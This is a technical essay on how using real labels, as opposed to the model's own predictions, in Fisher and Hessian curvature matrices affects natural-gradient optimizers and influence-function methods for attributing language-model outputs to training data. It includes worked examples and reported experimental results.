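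Let d be the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer on a yes-or-no question. At the single logit, the gradient has size d, the Fisher value is d(1 − d) and the empirical Fisher value is d². The last two columns of the table show the size of a preconditioned step, which is the gradient divided by each value:

| d | Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Step with Fisher | Step with empirical Fisher |
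|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 | 1.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0000000001 | 1.00001 | 100,000 |

The Fisher value shrinks like d and the empirical Fisher value like d². The same happens with a large vocabulary, where the Fisher entries at the logits add up to about 2d and the empirical Fisher entries to between d² and 2d². The claim about overfitted networks therefore needs a qualification for classifiers and language models, since both matrices go to zero but the empirical Fisher shrinks much faster.

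*An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents the empirical Fisher as a possible approximation to the Fisher for a well-trained model, whose probability for each label approaches 1. The difference between the two matrices does go to zero, but their ratio grows without limit, and any method that uses the inverse depends on the ratio.

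If d were the same for every yes-or-no question in a dataset, the empirical Fisher would be a constant multiple of the Fisher matrix and would rank the weights in the same order. In practice d varies a lot. A question with d = 0.1 counts about 90 times as much as one with d = 0.001 in the Fisher matrix, and 10,000 times as much in the empirical Fisher. The empirical Fisher of a well-trained model therefore mostly describes the few examples the model fits worst.

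Methods usually add a small constant, called damping, to a curvature matrix before inverting it. Damping makes the different rates matter even when d is uniform. With damping of 0.0001 and d = 0.001, the Fisher value is ten times the damping, but the empirical Fisher value is a hundredth of the damping. The damped empirical Fisher is then almost a constant, so dividing by it changes the gradient's size but leaves its direction nearly the same.

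Using the model's top prediction in place of the label doesn't solve this problem. Kunstner and colleagues note that some software does so to avoid sampling noise. When the model is right, its top prediction is the label, so the result is again d². In least squares, the most likely output is the prediction itself, so the gradient is always zero.

### Steps far from a minimum

Early in training, a model has had little time to match the data, so we have no reason to expect the two matrices to agree. Kunstner and colleagues compared them as preconditioners for linear models on small public datasets. They ran each method from zero weights for 100 steps, each using all the data, and searched separately for each method's best step size and damping.

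The empirical Fisher's performance varied by dataset. It worked well on a1a, a classification task with 1,605 examples. On BreastCancer, with 683 examples, its steps pointed in roughly the right direction but were the wrong size, so it performed poorly. On Boston, a regression task on 506 house prices, some of its steps pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient's.

Their search results also show how unpredictable the step sizes were. Across seven datasets, the best step size ranged from about 0.2 to 1.8 for the natural gradient and from about 0.04 to 2,400 for the empirical Fisher. Since the empirical Fisher is a sum of squared gradients, dividing a gradient by it gives something like the gradient's reciprocal. Doubling every residual in a regression doubles the gradient and quadruples the empirical Fisher, so the step is half as long when the model has further to go. When they started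 the Boston run from different points, the empirical Fisher did about as well as the natural gradient from points near the minimum but moved very slowly from points far away.

The starting point favoured the empirical Fisher on the two classification tasks. With zero weights, a yes-or-no model gives both answers a probability of 0.5, so both matrices have the same value, 0.25, at the logit. However, these are linear models with few features, chosen as simple counterexamples. They show that the substitution can fail badly, but not how often it does in large networks.

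Wu and colleagues tested larger models and identified a cause of the failures. They show that a step preconditioned with the empirical Fisher reduces the loss by about the same amount on every example in the batch when there are fewer examples than weights and little damping. An example that the model already fits well has a small gradient, so the step must move far along that gradient to reduce the loss by that amount. If two examples have gradients of length 1 and 0.01, the step moves 100 times as far along the second gradient as along the first. The best-fitted examples therefore dominate the step, even though the empirical Fisher itself comes mostly from the worst-fitted ones.

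Their remedy keeps the real labels and divides each example's outer product by the squared length of its gradient at the logits. In least squares, this cancels the factor r² and gives exactly the Fisher matrix, but in classification it doesn't give the Fisher matrix. For the yes-or-no question, it gives d²/d² = 1 instead of d(1 − d), which removes the effect of both the label and the model's confidence.

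They compared the methods in 15 settings, most of which fine-tuned the language model T5 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Prompt tuning trains a few vectors placed before the input, and LoRA trains small matrices added to the network. One setting trained an image model on CIFAR-100. The sampled Fisher used one draw from the model for each example, and damping was close to zero. The average test scores were:

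| Setting | Plain gradient | Empirical Fisher | Sampled Fisher | Rescaled labels | AdamW or Adafactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, prompt tuning | 67.4 | 48.1 | 69.7 | 79.3 | 77.1 |
| GLUE, LoRA | 77.3 | 63.1 | 76.5 | 79.3 | 80.1 |
| CIFAR-100, LoRA | 91.3 | 31.0 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Sampled labels did much better than unmodified real labels in all three rows. Wu and colleagues also measured how closely each step matched the exact natural gradient, by comparing how much the step changed the model's predictions with how much it reduced the loss. For most tasks and stages of training, the empirical Fisher's steps matched the natural gradient less closely than plain gradient steps did.

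Rescaled real labels did better than sampled labels, so the results don't show that sampled labels are always the better choice. If each draw has a 0.001 chance of differing from the model's top prediction (d = 0.001), there is an 85 per cent chance that all the draws agree with it in a batch of 160 examples, the size used to measure the match. When they all agree and the predictions are correct, the sampled matrix is identical to the empirical Fisher. The results also depend on the low damping. With a well-chosen damping value, the empirical Fisher could beat the plain gradient and the sampled Fisher could match the rescaled version, although the best value changed between tasks and during training.

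### Gradient noise and the sandwich covariance

The strongest defence of the label version is that it correctly measures something else. Training usually estimates the gradient from a few random examples, and the estimate varies with the examples drawn. If ḡ is the average gradient and S is the covariance of the individual gradients around it, then

empirical Fisher = S + ḡḡᵀ

This is an exact identity, and it requires real labels, because the noise in training comes from real examples. Kunstner and colleagues suggest it may explain why optimizers based on the empirical Fisher succeed. A sensible optimizer takes smaller steps where the gradient is unreliable. One known rule multiplies each weight's step by ḡ²/(ḡ² + σ²), where ḡ is now that weight's average gradient and σ² is its variance. The denominator is the weight's entry in the empirical Fisher. If two weights both have an average gradient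 of 1 but variances of 0.25 and 9, the rule multiplies their steps by 0.8 and 0.1. Kunstner and colleagues add that "empirical Fisher" may be an unfortunate name for a measure of noise.

In *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) class the Fisher matrix and the Hessian as measures of curvature and the label matrix, C, as a measure of noise. They avoid the name "empirical Fisher" for C. They prove that the squared distance between C and the Fisher matrix is at most a constant times the chi-squared divergence between the data and the model. For one input, this divergence is the sum, over all possible labels, of the squared gap between the true and predicted probabilities divided by the predicted probability.

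A low loss doesn't guarantee a low divergence. If the text always continues with "Canberra" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61 and the divergence is 4. If the model instead gives it 0.001, the loss rises about fourfold, to 6.9, but the divergence rises to 999. A few confident mistakes can therefore make the bound useless while hardly changing the average loss.

Thomas and colleagues trained five kinds of small network on three image datasets, shrinking the images to 7 by 7 pixels so that they could compute every matrix exactly. In some networks with a low training loss, C still differed greatly from the Fisher matrix. The difference was mostly in scale. After the early part of training, C, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian had a very high cosine similarity, but C was larger than the other two.

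This is evidence in favour of labels, and it agrees with the good match that Morwani and colleagues found with one example at a time. It is weaker evidence for methods that invert the matrix, because the cosine similarity between two matrices depends mostly on their largest entries, while their inverses depend mostly on the smallest. For example, the diagonal matrices diag(1, 0.01) and diag(1, 0.0001) have a cosine similarity of 0.99995, but their inverses differ by a factor of 100 in the second direction.

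Thomas and colleagues also show why an optimizer might need information about noise even if it knew the curvature exactly. They simulated a problem with 20 weights, a known Hessian and noisy gradients, and counted the steps needed to bring the expected loss within 0.01 of its minimum. When the noise was largest in the directions of high curvature, Newton's method, which preconditions with the Hessian, needed 29 steps and plain gradient descent needed 2,090. When the noise was largest in the flattest directions, Newton's method needed 2,663 steps and gradient descent needed 1,731. In flat directions, Newton's method divides the gradient by a small curvature, which enlarges the noise along with the step.

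Statistics has long used both matrices together. Suppose one fits a model to N examples and wants to know how much the fitted weights would vary with a different sample. The average gradient at the best weights varies with covariance C/N, and the fitted weights respond to a change in the gradient through the inverse Hessian, so their covariance is approximately

H⁻¹ C H⁻¹ / N

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because the label matrix C sits between two copies of the inverse curvature. C can be dropped only if the model is correctly specified, since C then equals H and the formula reduces to the inverse Fisher matrix divided by N.

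Suppose we estimate an average from N values with a variance of 2, but the model assumes a variance of 1. The Hessian and the Fisher matrix are both 1, and C is 2. The sandwich formula gives the correct variance for the estimated average, 2/N. Using the inverse of the Fisher matrix alone gives 1/N, half the correct value, and using the inverse of C alone gives 0.5/N, a quarter of it. Using C as the curvature would therefore make the estimate look more certain when the data are noisier.

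The Takeuchi information criterion uses the same two matrices to estimate how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The estimate is the trace of H⁻¹C (the sum of its diagonal entries) divided by N. When C equals H, this reduces to the number of weights divided by N. Thomas and colleagues found that the criterion tracked the actual gap closely across their networks when they computed both matrices on test data. The Hessian alone tracked it much less well. Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix made almost no difference, so the criterion worked well with the model's own predictions for the curvature and real labels for the noise.

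### Sampled and real labels in language-model training

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison for training language models from scratch, using the Sophia optimizer. They tested several estimates of the curvature, keeping the clipping rule (a cap on the size of each weight's step) and the interval between estimates the same. Over runs of 100,000 to 400,000 steps, the estimate from sampled labels gave better results than squared gradients from real labels.

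The comparison changes more than the labels, though, because squaring a batch's average gradient adds an unwanted mean-gradient term only when the labels are real. Computing the real-label estimate one example at a time would separate the two effects. Capping the steps without any curvature estimate also beat AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, so capping accounts for part of Sophia's advantage over AdamW.

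Most newer optimizers still use real labels. According to *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026), the widely used optimizers Adam, Shampoo and SOAP all implicitly rely on the empirical Fisher instead of the true one. *DyKAF* (2025) treats Shampoo and SOAP as approximations of the empirical Fisher and tries to make the approximation more accurate. *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) justifies this family by saying that the empirical Fisher approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix through its link with the true Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues dispute this justification.

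These optimizers clearly work. Abreu, Kakade and colleagues (2025) report in *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* that Shampoo beat Adam by 28 per cent in AlgoPerf, a benchmark of training algorithms. But they differ from natural gradient descent in ways that hide the faults of the empirical Fisher. Adam divides by the square root of the average squared gradient. With a single steady gradient, this divides the gradient by its own size, leaving only its sign. The root keeps the step from growing as the gradient shrinks, but it also keeps the step from responding to curvature the way a Newton step does. Shampoo's formula includes a similar root, and whether it belongs there is a matter of recent discussion, according to *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025).

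Abreu and colleagues measured how much performance is lost to these approximations by training language models of up to 150 million weights with the full Gauss-Newton matrix, without storing it. At each update they replaced the network with a linear approximation and the loss with a quadratic one, and used another optimizer, Muon, to minimise the result. The curvature at the logits was therefore exact and label-free, with no sampling noise. With very large batches, this method reached the target loss in 54 updates, compared with 78 for a version that ignored the curvature between layers and 292 for SOAP.

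We can't credit the whole gap between 78 and 292 to the choice of labels, because SOAP also averages gradients over the batch, compresses each layer's matrix and takes a square root, and the experiment didn't vary these separately. Each Gauss-Newton update also contained many steps of Muon. With batches of up to 4 million tokens, SOAP and the Gauss-Newton method performed about equally well. The experiment does show that accurate curvature can help a great deal when the batch is large enough to suppress the noise.

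Curvature may not be the right thing to approximate when gradients are noisier or coordinates are poorly chosen. *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of scaling when both use only a diagonal matrix. It proves that Gauss-Newton scaling, which is optimal for linear regression in well-chosen coordinates, can be suboptimal in poorly chosen ones. Adam's scaling has advantages there and in a variant of logistic regression. Experiments on artificial problems and on the image dataset CIFAR-10 supported the theory. Adam's success is therefore weak evidence that squared label gradients approximate curvature, since they can be useful without doing so.

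### What training success implies for attribution

An optimizer only has to lower the loss. Its developers can adjust the step size, damping, clipping and roots until it does, and they can check the loss at every step. These adjustments may compensate for an error in the curvature matrix so that it does little harm. An attribution method usually has no such check. If it multiplies a gradient by the wrong inverse, the error goes directly into the scores, and the resulting list of influential documents or important weights can still look plausible.

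Kunstner and colleagues raise a similar concern about research that uses the empirical Fisher to study the properties of neural networks. They write that wrong conclusions about networks are arguably more worrying than a slower optimizer, and they recommend the true Fisher in virtually all cases where one wants curvature.

The label matrix can still be useful for explanation when it gives poor training results, since an analyst may want to know how strongly a weight affects the known answers, or how much the direction it should move varies between examples. But the optimizer experiments show that the two matrices are not interchangeable. With little damping, changing only the source of the labels raised the average GLUE score under prompt tuning from 48.1 to 69.7. Testing whether such a change also makes an attribution more accurate requires a different experiment, such as removing the training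 examples with the highest scores, retraining the model and checking whether its output changes as predicted.

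## Which gradients should use labels when tracing an output to training data?

Removing a training example and retraining directly measures how much the model's output depended on that example, but retraining a large language model once for every training document is infeasible. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example from a single trained model. They multiply the gradient of the query, the inverse of a curvature matrix and the gradient of the training example. Computing each of these requires target outputs, and the case for using labels as the targets is different for each.

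### Where the three factors come from

Suppose the trained weights θ* minimise J, the average loss over N examples. If one example z gets a small extra weight ε, the best weights shift to a point where

∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

As ε grows from zero, the weights must move so that this equation stays true. Differentiating it with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

where H is the Hessian of J. Solving for dθ/dε and applying the chain rule to the query f, the number the analyst wants to explain, gives

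influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying a training example's influence by 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, estimates the effect of adding a second copy of the example, and multiplying it by −1/N estimates the effect of deleting it. Grosse and colleagues multiply the query gradient by the inverse curvature once per query, then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient.

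### Training gradients need the real label

The training gradient comes from the term ε∇L(z, θ), where L is the loss that training lowered. If a document continues with "Canberra", extra weight on it pushes the model towards Canberra, whatever the model would have predicted. A label sampled from the model would give the effect of a document that doesn't exist. In the capital-city example, seven draws out of ten would produce a document naming Sydney as the capital. Averaging the scores over many draws wouldn't help, because they average to zero, which would leave every document with no influence.

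One drawback of label gradients is that they shrink as the model learns, so the pages it learned an answer from can end up with almost no credit. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, suspect that this happened when they traced facts to the training text of a model with 8 billion parameters. For the most common facts, fewer of the top-ranked passages stated the fact or mentioned the right names. The model may have learned such facts early, leaving little gradient by the end of training. Gradients from earlier in training would address this better than a different label.

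Their method, TrackStar, reduces the problem by scaling every corrected gradient to the same length. For a model with a single logit, the label then affects only the gradient's sign, because the scaling removes the size of the residual. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar normalisation in its method, LoGra, because documents with very large gradients otherwise ranked highest for many unrelated queries. A normalised score measures the example's effect on the query relative to its effect on the model as a whole, so it no longer estimates what would happen if the example were removed.

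### The query depends on the analyst's question

The choice of query can change the sign of a training sentence's influence. Suppose the three logits in the capital-city example are the model's only weights, and leave out the curvature for now. The training sentence, which ends with "Canberra", has an influence of 1.14 on the log-probability of Canberra and −0.36 on that of Sydney. It helps to explain why Canberra's probability is as high as 0.2, but it counts against Sydney, the answer the model favours. Influences subtract as gradients do, so the influence on the contrast between Sydney and Canberra is −0.36 − 1.14 = −1.5.

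The loss on correct answers suits an analyst who wants to know which data helped or harmed the model's performance. *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the average loss on a validation set for this reason. In its notation, a negative influence means that giving a training example more weight would lower the validation loss.

Explaining a model's mistake requires using the model's own answer as the query. Chang and colleagues mostly traced the correct answers to 5,415 factual prompts, but for the 1,592 prompts that the model got wrong, they also traced the model's answers. For 28.5 per cent of these, the ten most influential passages included one that supported the model's answer, often because that answer was also correct. For example, the dataset lists Ricky Gervais as a comedian, but the model answered "actor", and the top passage describes him as an actor. The model also said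 that "Présent" was in English instead of French, and one of the top passages was a web page that repeated the word "English" many times. Using the correct answers as queries would have meant searching for passages that support "comedian" and "French" instead.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also used completions written by the models they studied. They chose 40 factual questions for each model so that it got half of them wrong, and 40 reasoning questions for which the completion included the model's working. To compare completions, they divided each influence by the completion's negative log-probability. The divisor is 0.36 for a completion with a probability of 0.7 and 1.61 for one with a probability of 0.2, so a document that raises both log-probabilities by the same amount scores 4.5 times as high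 for the first.

Treating the loss on the completion as a proxy for accuracy makes sense only if the completion is right. When it is wrong, the highest-scoring documents are the ones that made the wrong answer more likely.

### Curvature from the model's own predictions

The derivation gives a reason to use labels in the curvature as well, because its Hessian is the curvature of the loss on real labels. But it assumes that training reached a minimum, and networks usually stop before that. The Hessian can then have negative eigenvalues, which means that the loss curves downwards in some directions. Also, if we deleted an example and resumed training, the weights would move partly because the model was still learning from all the other examples.

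Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, regard this extra learning as a nuisance and define a question that leaves it out. Their *proximal Bregman response function* gives the weights that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ D(ŷᵢ, ŷᵢˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the trained weights, ŷᵢˢ are the trained model's outputs and ŷᵢ are the new outputs. The first term penalises changes in the model's predictions across the training set. The second adds weight to the example under study, or removes it if ε is negative. The third keeps the weights near their old values and is the source of the damping.

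D is the Bregman divergence, which is the loss minus its tangent at the old outputs:

D(ŷ, ŷˢ) = L(ŷ, y) − L(ŷˢ, y) − ∇L(ŷˢ, y)ᵀ (ŷ − ŷˢ)

The label y appears in this formula but cancels out for cross-entropy. It affects only a term that is linear in the logits, and subtracting the tangent removes every linear term. This leaves the KL divergence from the old predictions to the new ones. Bae and colleagues describe it as training on a dataset with the model's own probabilities in place of the labels.

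When ε is zero, the trained weights minimise this objective exactly, even if training stopped early. We can therefore repeat the derivation. The Hessian of the first term again splits into the Gauss-Newton matrix G and a part that depends on the slope of D at the outputs. That slope is zero at the old predictions, which leaves

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

For a softmax model, G is the Fisher matrix. The only label in the result belongs to the example being studied, and it enters through the training gradient.

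The capital-city example shows what this means in practice. The targets are now the model's own 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, plus a small extra weight ε on Canberra. With negligible damping, the best new probabilities are 0.7/(1 + ε) for Sydney, (0.2 + ε)/(1 + ε) for Canberra and 0.1/(1 + ε) for Melbourne. Canberra's log-probability rises by about 4ε, and the other two each fall by about ε. The Fisher matrix gives exactly these influences, as the table shows:

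| Query | No curvature | Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | −0.36 | −1 | −0.32 |
| Canberra | 1.14 | 4 | 1 |
| Melbourne | 0.24 | −1 | 0.21 |

Without curvature, a document about Canberra appears to make Melbourne more likely. Using the empirical Fisher, built here from the one sentence, gives the same wrong result.

One can object that this argument is circular. The new objective holds the model's other predictions in place, so of course its curvature comes from those predictions. An analyst who wants to know what retraining would do hasn't asked that question, and the two answers can be far apart. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 training examples, one at a time, from small image classifiers and compared the predicted changes in test loss with the actual ones. These are the correlations on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits:

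| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the trained weights | Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The correlation with retraining was 0.999 for logistic regression, where the original derivation holds. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the Bregman response, and they acknowledge that they didn't test how well it captures the training phenomena they ultimately care about.

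The objection is a reason to doubt influence functions in general, but it doesn't favour the empirical Fisher. Retraining from a minimum leads to the Hessian, which differs from the Gauss-Newton matrix only by the residual term. To arrive at the empirical Fisher, one would have to replace the divergence with

(1/2N) Σᵢ (L(zᵢ, θ) − L(zᵢ, θˢ))²

which holds the loss on each label at its current value. Ordinary training has no such goal. It would happily lower the loss on every example, and it resists changes to predictions that already fit, where this penalty is weakest.

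### How close the Fisher matrix comes to retraining

Lev and Wilson (2026), in *Influence Estimation in Statistical Models Using the Fisher Information Matrix*, analyse the accuracy of Fisher-based influence estimates and compare them with Hessian-based ones. Their preprint, which Lev and Wilson (2024) titled *The Approximate Fisher Influence Function*, gives an explicit error bound. It assumes that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and that the output distribution belongs to an exponential family. The distance between the estimated weights and the weights from retraining without one example is then at most

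2QC²g/(n²μ²) + Mg²/(n²μ³) + 2gC′E/(nμ²)

n is the number of examples, g is the length of the removed example's gradient, and μ is the smallest curvature the loss can have. M bounds how fast the Hessian changes, and Q bounds the curvature of the loss at the outputs. C and C′ bound how fast the outputs and their gradients change with the weights. E is the sum of the sizes of the residuals, so E/n is their average size.

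With the other constants fixed, the first two terms shrink in proportion to the inverse square of the number of examples. The third term comes from replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, and it shrinks only as the average residual does. It is zero for a linear model, where C′ is zero and the two matrices are identical. It also approaches zero as the model approaches a perfect fit to its labels, the same limit in which the empirical Fisher loses its information about curvature.

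The bound doesn't cover neural networks, whose loss isn't strongly convex, but Lev and Wilson ran experiments on them. They trained two image classifiers to tell planes from cars and traced the 30 test images with the highest loss. They identified the same influential training images with the Fisher matrix as with the Hessian, and each score changed by less than 20 per cent of the largest score. They also used influence estimates to predict the test loss of a very wide network without retraining it. The Hessian-based estimate failed, while the Fisher-based one followed the test loss and took about half the time.

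These results support using the Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. They don't measure the effect of replacing the model's outputs with labels, but Lev and Wilson say that many attribution methods rely entirely on the empirical Fisher and that it is known to underperform in several settings.

### K-FAC, EK-FAC and pseudo-gradients

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Fisher matrix has a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces this with two matrices of a million entries each. Let a be the list of the layer's inputs, and let δ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight between input j and output k is aⱼδₖ, so the layer's whole gradient is the Kronecker product a ⊗ δ, which contains every such product. K-FAC then makes the approximation

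E[aaᵀ ⊗ δδᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[δδᵀ] = A ⊗ S

It treats a and δ as independent and ignores the curvature between layers. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so a computer needs to invert only two matrices of 1,000 rows each.

The choice between labels and sampled outputs affects δ, and therefore S, but not a or A. Grosse and colleagues compute δ from sampled outputs and call these gradients "pseudo-gradients" to distinguish them from the training gradients in the same formula. The empirical Fisher's general faults are one reason to avoid labels here. Another, specific to this use, is that the Bregman derivation requires the Gauss-Newton matrix, which equals the average outer product of the pseudo-gradients.

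EK-FAC corrects part of K-FAC's error. Each matrix has eigenvectors, and combining those of A with those of S gives a million directions for the layer. In each direction, K-FAC takes the curvature to be the product of two eigenvalues, one from each matrix. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature in each one, as the average squared pseudo-gradient along it:

Λᵢ = E[(qᵢᵀ Dθ)²]

where qᵢ is the direction and Dθ is the pseudo-gradient for the layer's weights. Damping adds λ to every Λᵢ before the inversion. If the gradients came from real labels, Λᵢ would be smallest in the directions where the model fits its data best, and the inverse would enlarge the influence of examples in those directions.

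Iterative methods avoid both the compression and the sampling. LiSSA, for example, repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Gauss-Newton matrix without storing the matrix. But according to Grosse and colleagues, it often needs thousands of iterations, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

### Four examples in which labels reverse the ranking

The effect of labels on a ranking is easy to check by hand in least squares. Suppose a linear model has two weights and four training examples. Two examples have features (1, 0) and residuals of +1 and −1. The other two have features (0, 1) and residuals of +0.1 and −0.1. The query is the model's prediction at (1, 1), which is the sum of the two weights.

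Each weight is the average of two labels. If we remove one example, the weight becomes the other example's label, so the prediction changes by 1 for the first pair and by 0.1 for the second.

Summed over the examples, the Fisher matrix is diag(2, 2), which in this linear model equals the Hessian. Dividing each training gradient by 2 gives influences of 0.5 and 0.05. The empirical Fisher multiplies each example's contribution by its squared residual, which gives diag(2, 0.02). The influences are then 1/2 = 0.5 and 0.1/0.02 = 5:

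| Removed example | True change | Fisher estimate | Empirical Fisher estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual of size 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Residual of size 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 |

The Fisher estimates are half the true size but have the right ratio of ten to one. The empirical Fisher estimates invert this ratio because they divide a gradient proportional to the residual by a curvature proportional to the residual's square. As a result, they rank the least influential examples highest.

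In this example, damping corrects the order of the influences only when it exceeds 0.2. Choe and colleagues follow Grosse and colleagues in setting the damping to a tenth of the average eigenvalue. The damping then shrinks with the matrix, so a uniform fall in the residuals wouldn't change the ranking. But the residuals here are uneven, and the rule gives the empirical Fisher a damping of 0.101 and influences of 0.48 and 0.83, which are still in the wrong order. With very heavy damping, the estimates approach the plain product of the gradients, whose ratio is correct here because the two features have the same scale.

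Scaling the gradients to unit length doesn't fix the ranking either. With the Fisher matrix, all four examples then score 0.71 in magnitude, because scaling removes the effect of the residuals. With the empirical Fisher, the first pair scores 0.10 and the second 0.995, because the distorted curvature has already changed the direction of the query gradient.

The example is extreme because each feature has residuals of only one size. If each feature had four examples, with residuals of ±1 and ±0.1, the empirical Fisher would have equal entries for the two weights and would rank the examples correctly. The risk of a wrong ranking is greatest when two kinds of data depend on different weights and the model fits one kind much better than the other, as it might with text in a common language and text in a rare one.

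### Leverage and self-influence

The missing factor of two comes from leverage, a standard quantity in regression. An example's leverage is

h = xᵀ (Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ x

which is how far the model's prediction for the example would move if its label moved by 1. All four examples have a leverage of 0.5. The exact effect of removing an example in linear regression is the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, and 0.5/0.5 and 0.05/0.5 give the true changes of 1 and 0.1. The leverages always add up to the number of weights, two in this case. When examples far outnumber weights, most leverages are therefore small and the correction hardly matters.

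*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) starts from the equivalent formula for logistic regression, which has the same kind of denominator. It drops the denominator because leaving it out made little difference to the estimates.

Leverage also shows what an attribution loses when it averages over the model's outputs. An example's self-influence is the product sᵀF⁻¹s of its own score with itself, weighted by the inverse curvature. Analysts use it to find examples that the model has had to accommodate individually, including mislabelled ones. In least squares, the score for the real label is the feature vector times minus the residual, so the self-influence is

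r²h

If we instead draw the output from the model, which assumes a noise variance of 1, r² averages to 1, leaving only the leverage h, which depends on how unusual the input is. The label version also depends on how far the model's prediction is from the label.

All four examples have a leverage of 0.5, but their self-influence computed with labels is 0.5 for the first pair and 0.005 for the second. For a softmax model, the average is the trace of F⁻¹ times the example's own contribution to F, which also doesn't depend on the label. Two copies of the capital-city prompt, one continuing with "Canberra" and the other with "Sydney", would therefore get the same value, so the average can't be used to tell which one is mislabelled.

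An analyst looking for mislabelled data should therefore use the real label in the score and the model's outputs in the curvature. Using labels in both can erase the signal, which is the size of the residual. With the empirical Fisher, self-influence is 1/2 for each example in the first pair and 0.01/0.02 for each in the second, so all four examples get 0.5.

### What five attribution methods use

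Authors often describe a curvature matrix as the Hessian or the Fisher when the formula contains label gradients. The table goes by the formulas:

| Method | Query | Training gradient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC (Grosse and colleagues) | Log-probability of a chosen reply | Loss on the real text | Gauss-Newton matrix, from sampled outputs |
| TRAK (Park and colleagues) | Log-odds of the label | Log-odds of the label, times one minus its probability | Outer products of the label's log-odds gradients |
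| TrackStar (Chang and colleagues) | Loss on the correct answer, or on the model's own wrong answer | Loss on the real text | Squares and outer products of loss gradients, from real text and correct answers |
| DataInf (Kwon and colleagues) | Average loss on validation labels | Loss on the labels | Empirical Fisher, with an approximate inverse |
| LoGra (Choe and colleagues) | Loss on the model's own reply, in the language-model experiments | Loss on the real text | Empirical Fisher of compressed gradients |

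All five use labels for the training gradient, and only EK-FAC samples outputs for the curvature.

Kwon and colleagues justify their matrix with Bartlett's second identity, which they state uses an average over the model's distribution. They then average over gradients at the training labels instead, where the identity isn't guaranteed to hold. They test their method, DataInf, against what they call the exact influence function, which uses the same label-based matrix. A high correlation between the two shows that their fast inverse works, but it can't show whether labels were a good choice.

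DataInf's fast inverse happens to reduce the effect of the labels. It inverts a damped matrix for each example separately and averages the inverses, instead of averaging the matrices and inverting once. For the four examples and the same damping rule, this gives influences of about 5.1 and 0.85, which are both too large but in the right order. Half of the examples have no gradient along any given feature, so their inverses there are one over the damping. These large, equal terms dominate the average, which brings the result closer to the plain product of the gradients.

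Choe and colleagues explicitly approximate the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, and then the Fisher matrix with the empirical Fisher. They also assume that query gradients, which come from text the model wrote, follow roughly the same distribution as training gradients, which come from text people wrote. From these assumptions they derive that every eigenvector of the curvature contributes about equally to the influence before damping. This follows directly from using the empirical Fisher for the training gradients, but for the query gradients it requires the empirical Fisher to match the Fisher matrix, which depends on how well the model's predictions match the data.

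TRAK uses labels in its curvature but avoids the squared residual by taking the gradient of the label's log-odds, which equals the label's score divided by one minus the label's probability. For Canberra, this turns (−0.7, 0.8, −0.1) into (−0.875, 1, −0.125). The label's own entry is always 1, however confident the model is. With two classes, the outer product of this gradient doesn't depend on the label. The correct matrix for logistic regression also weights each example by p(1 − p), but Park and colleagues found that these weights had little effect and dropped them. TRAK's use of log-odds resembles Wu and colleagues' use of rescaled labels in optimization.

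TrackStar uses part of its matrix more as a filter than as an estimate of the training loss's curvature. It first divides each gradient by the root of the average squared gradient that the optimizer recorded during training. It then applies a second matrix, which mixes gradient outer products from the training text with gradient outer products from the queries. The queries get 90 per cent of the weight in one experiment and 99 per cent in another. Chang and colleagues added them because the top results otherwise tended to resemble the prompts in wording. The mixture suppresses the gradient components that the queries have in common, about 1,000 out of some 65,000. Real targets are a reasonable choice for this filter because the gradients it has to suppress come from those same targets.

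Much of the remaining use of labels is for convenience. *Generalized Group Data Attribution* (2024) describes the empirical Fisher as a biased but practical approximation that avoids sampling outputs. This saves computation for a method like LoGra, which already computes a label gradient for every training document and can build the empirical Fisher from those. Sampling outputs would require extra gradients, though not for every document. Ruis and colleagues estimated the curvature from 100,000 documents, then computed training gradients for 5 million. They report that the training gradients remained the bottleneck.

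## How much does the choice change data-attribution results?

Sampling labels for the curvature takes extra computation, which is worthwhile only if it makes the attributions more accurate. In the most direct test, on models that generate images, the gain was 1.5 to 3 percentage points, while other choices in the same study changed the result by more than 10.

### Checking attributions by retraining

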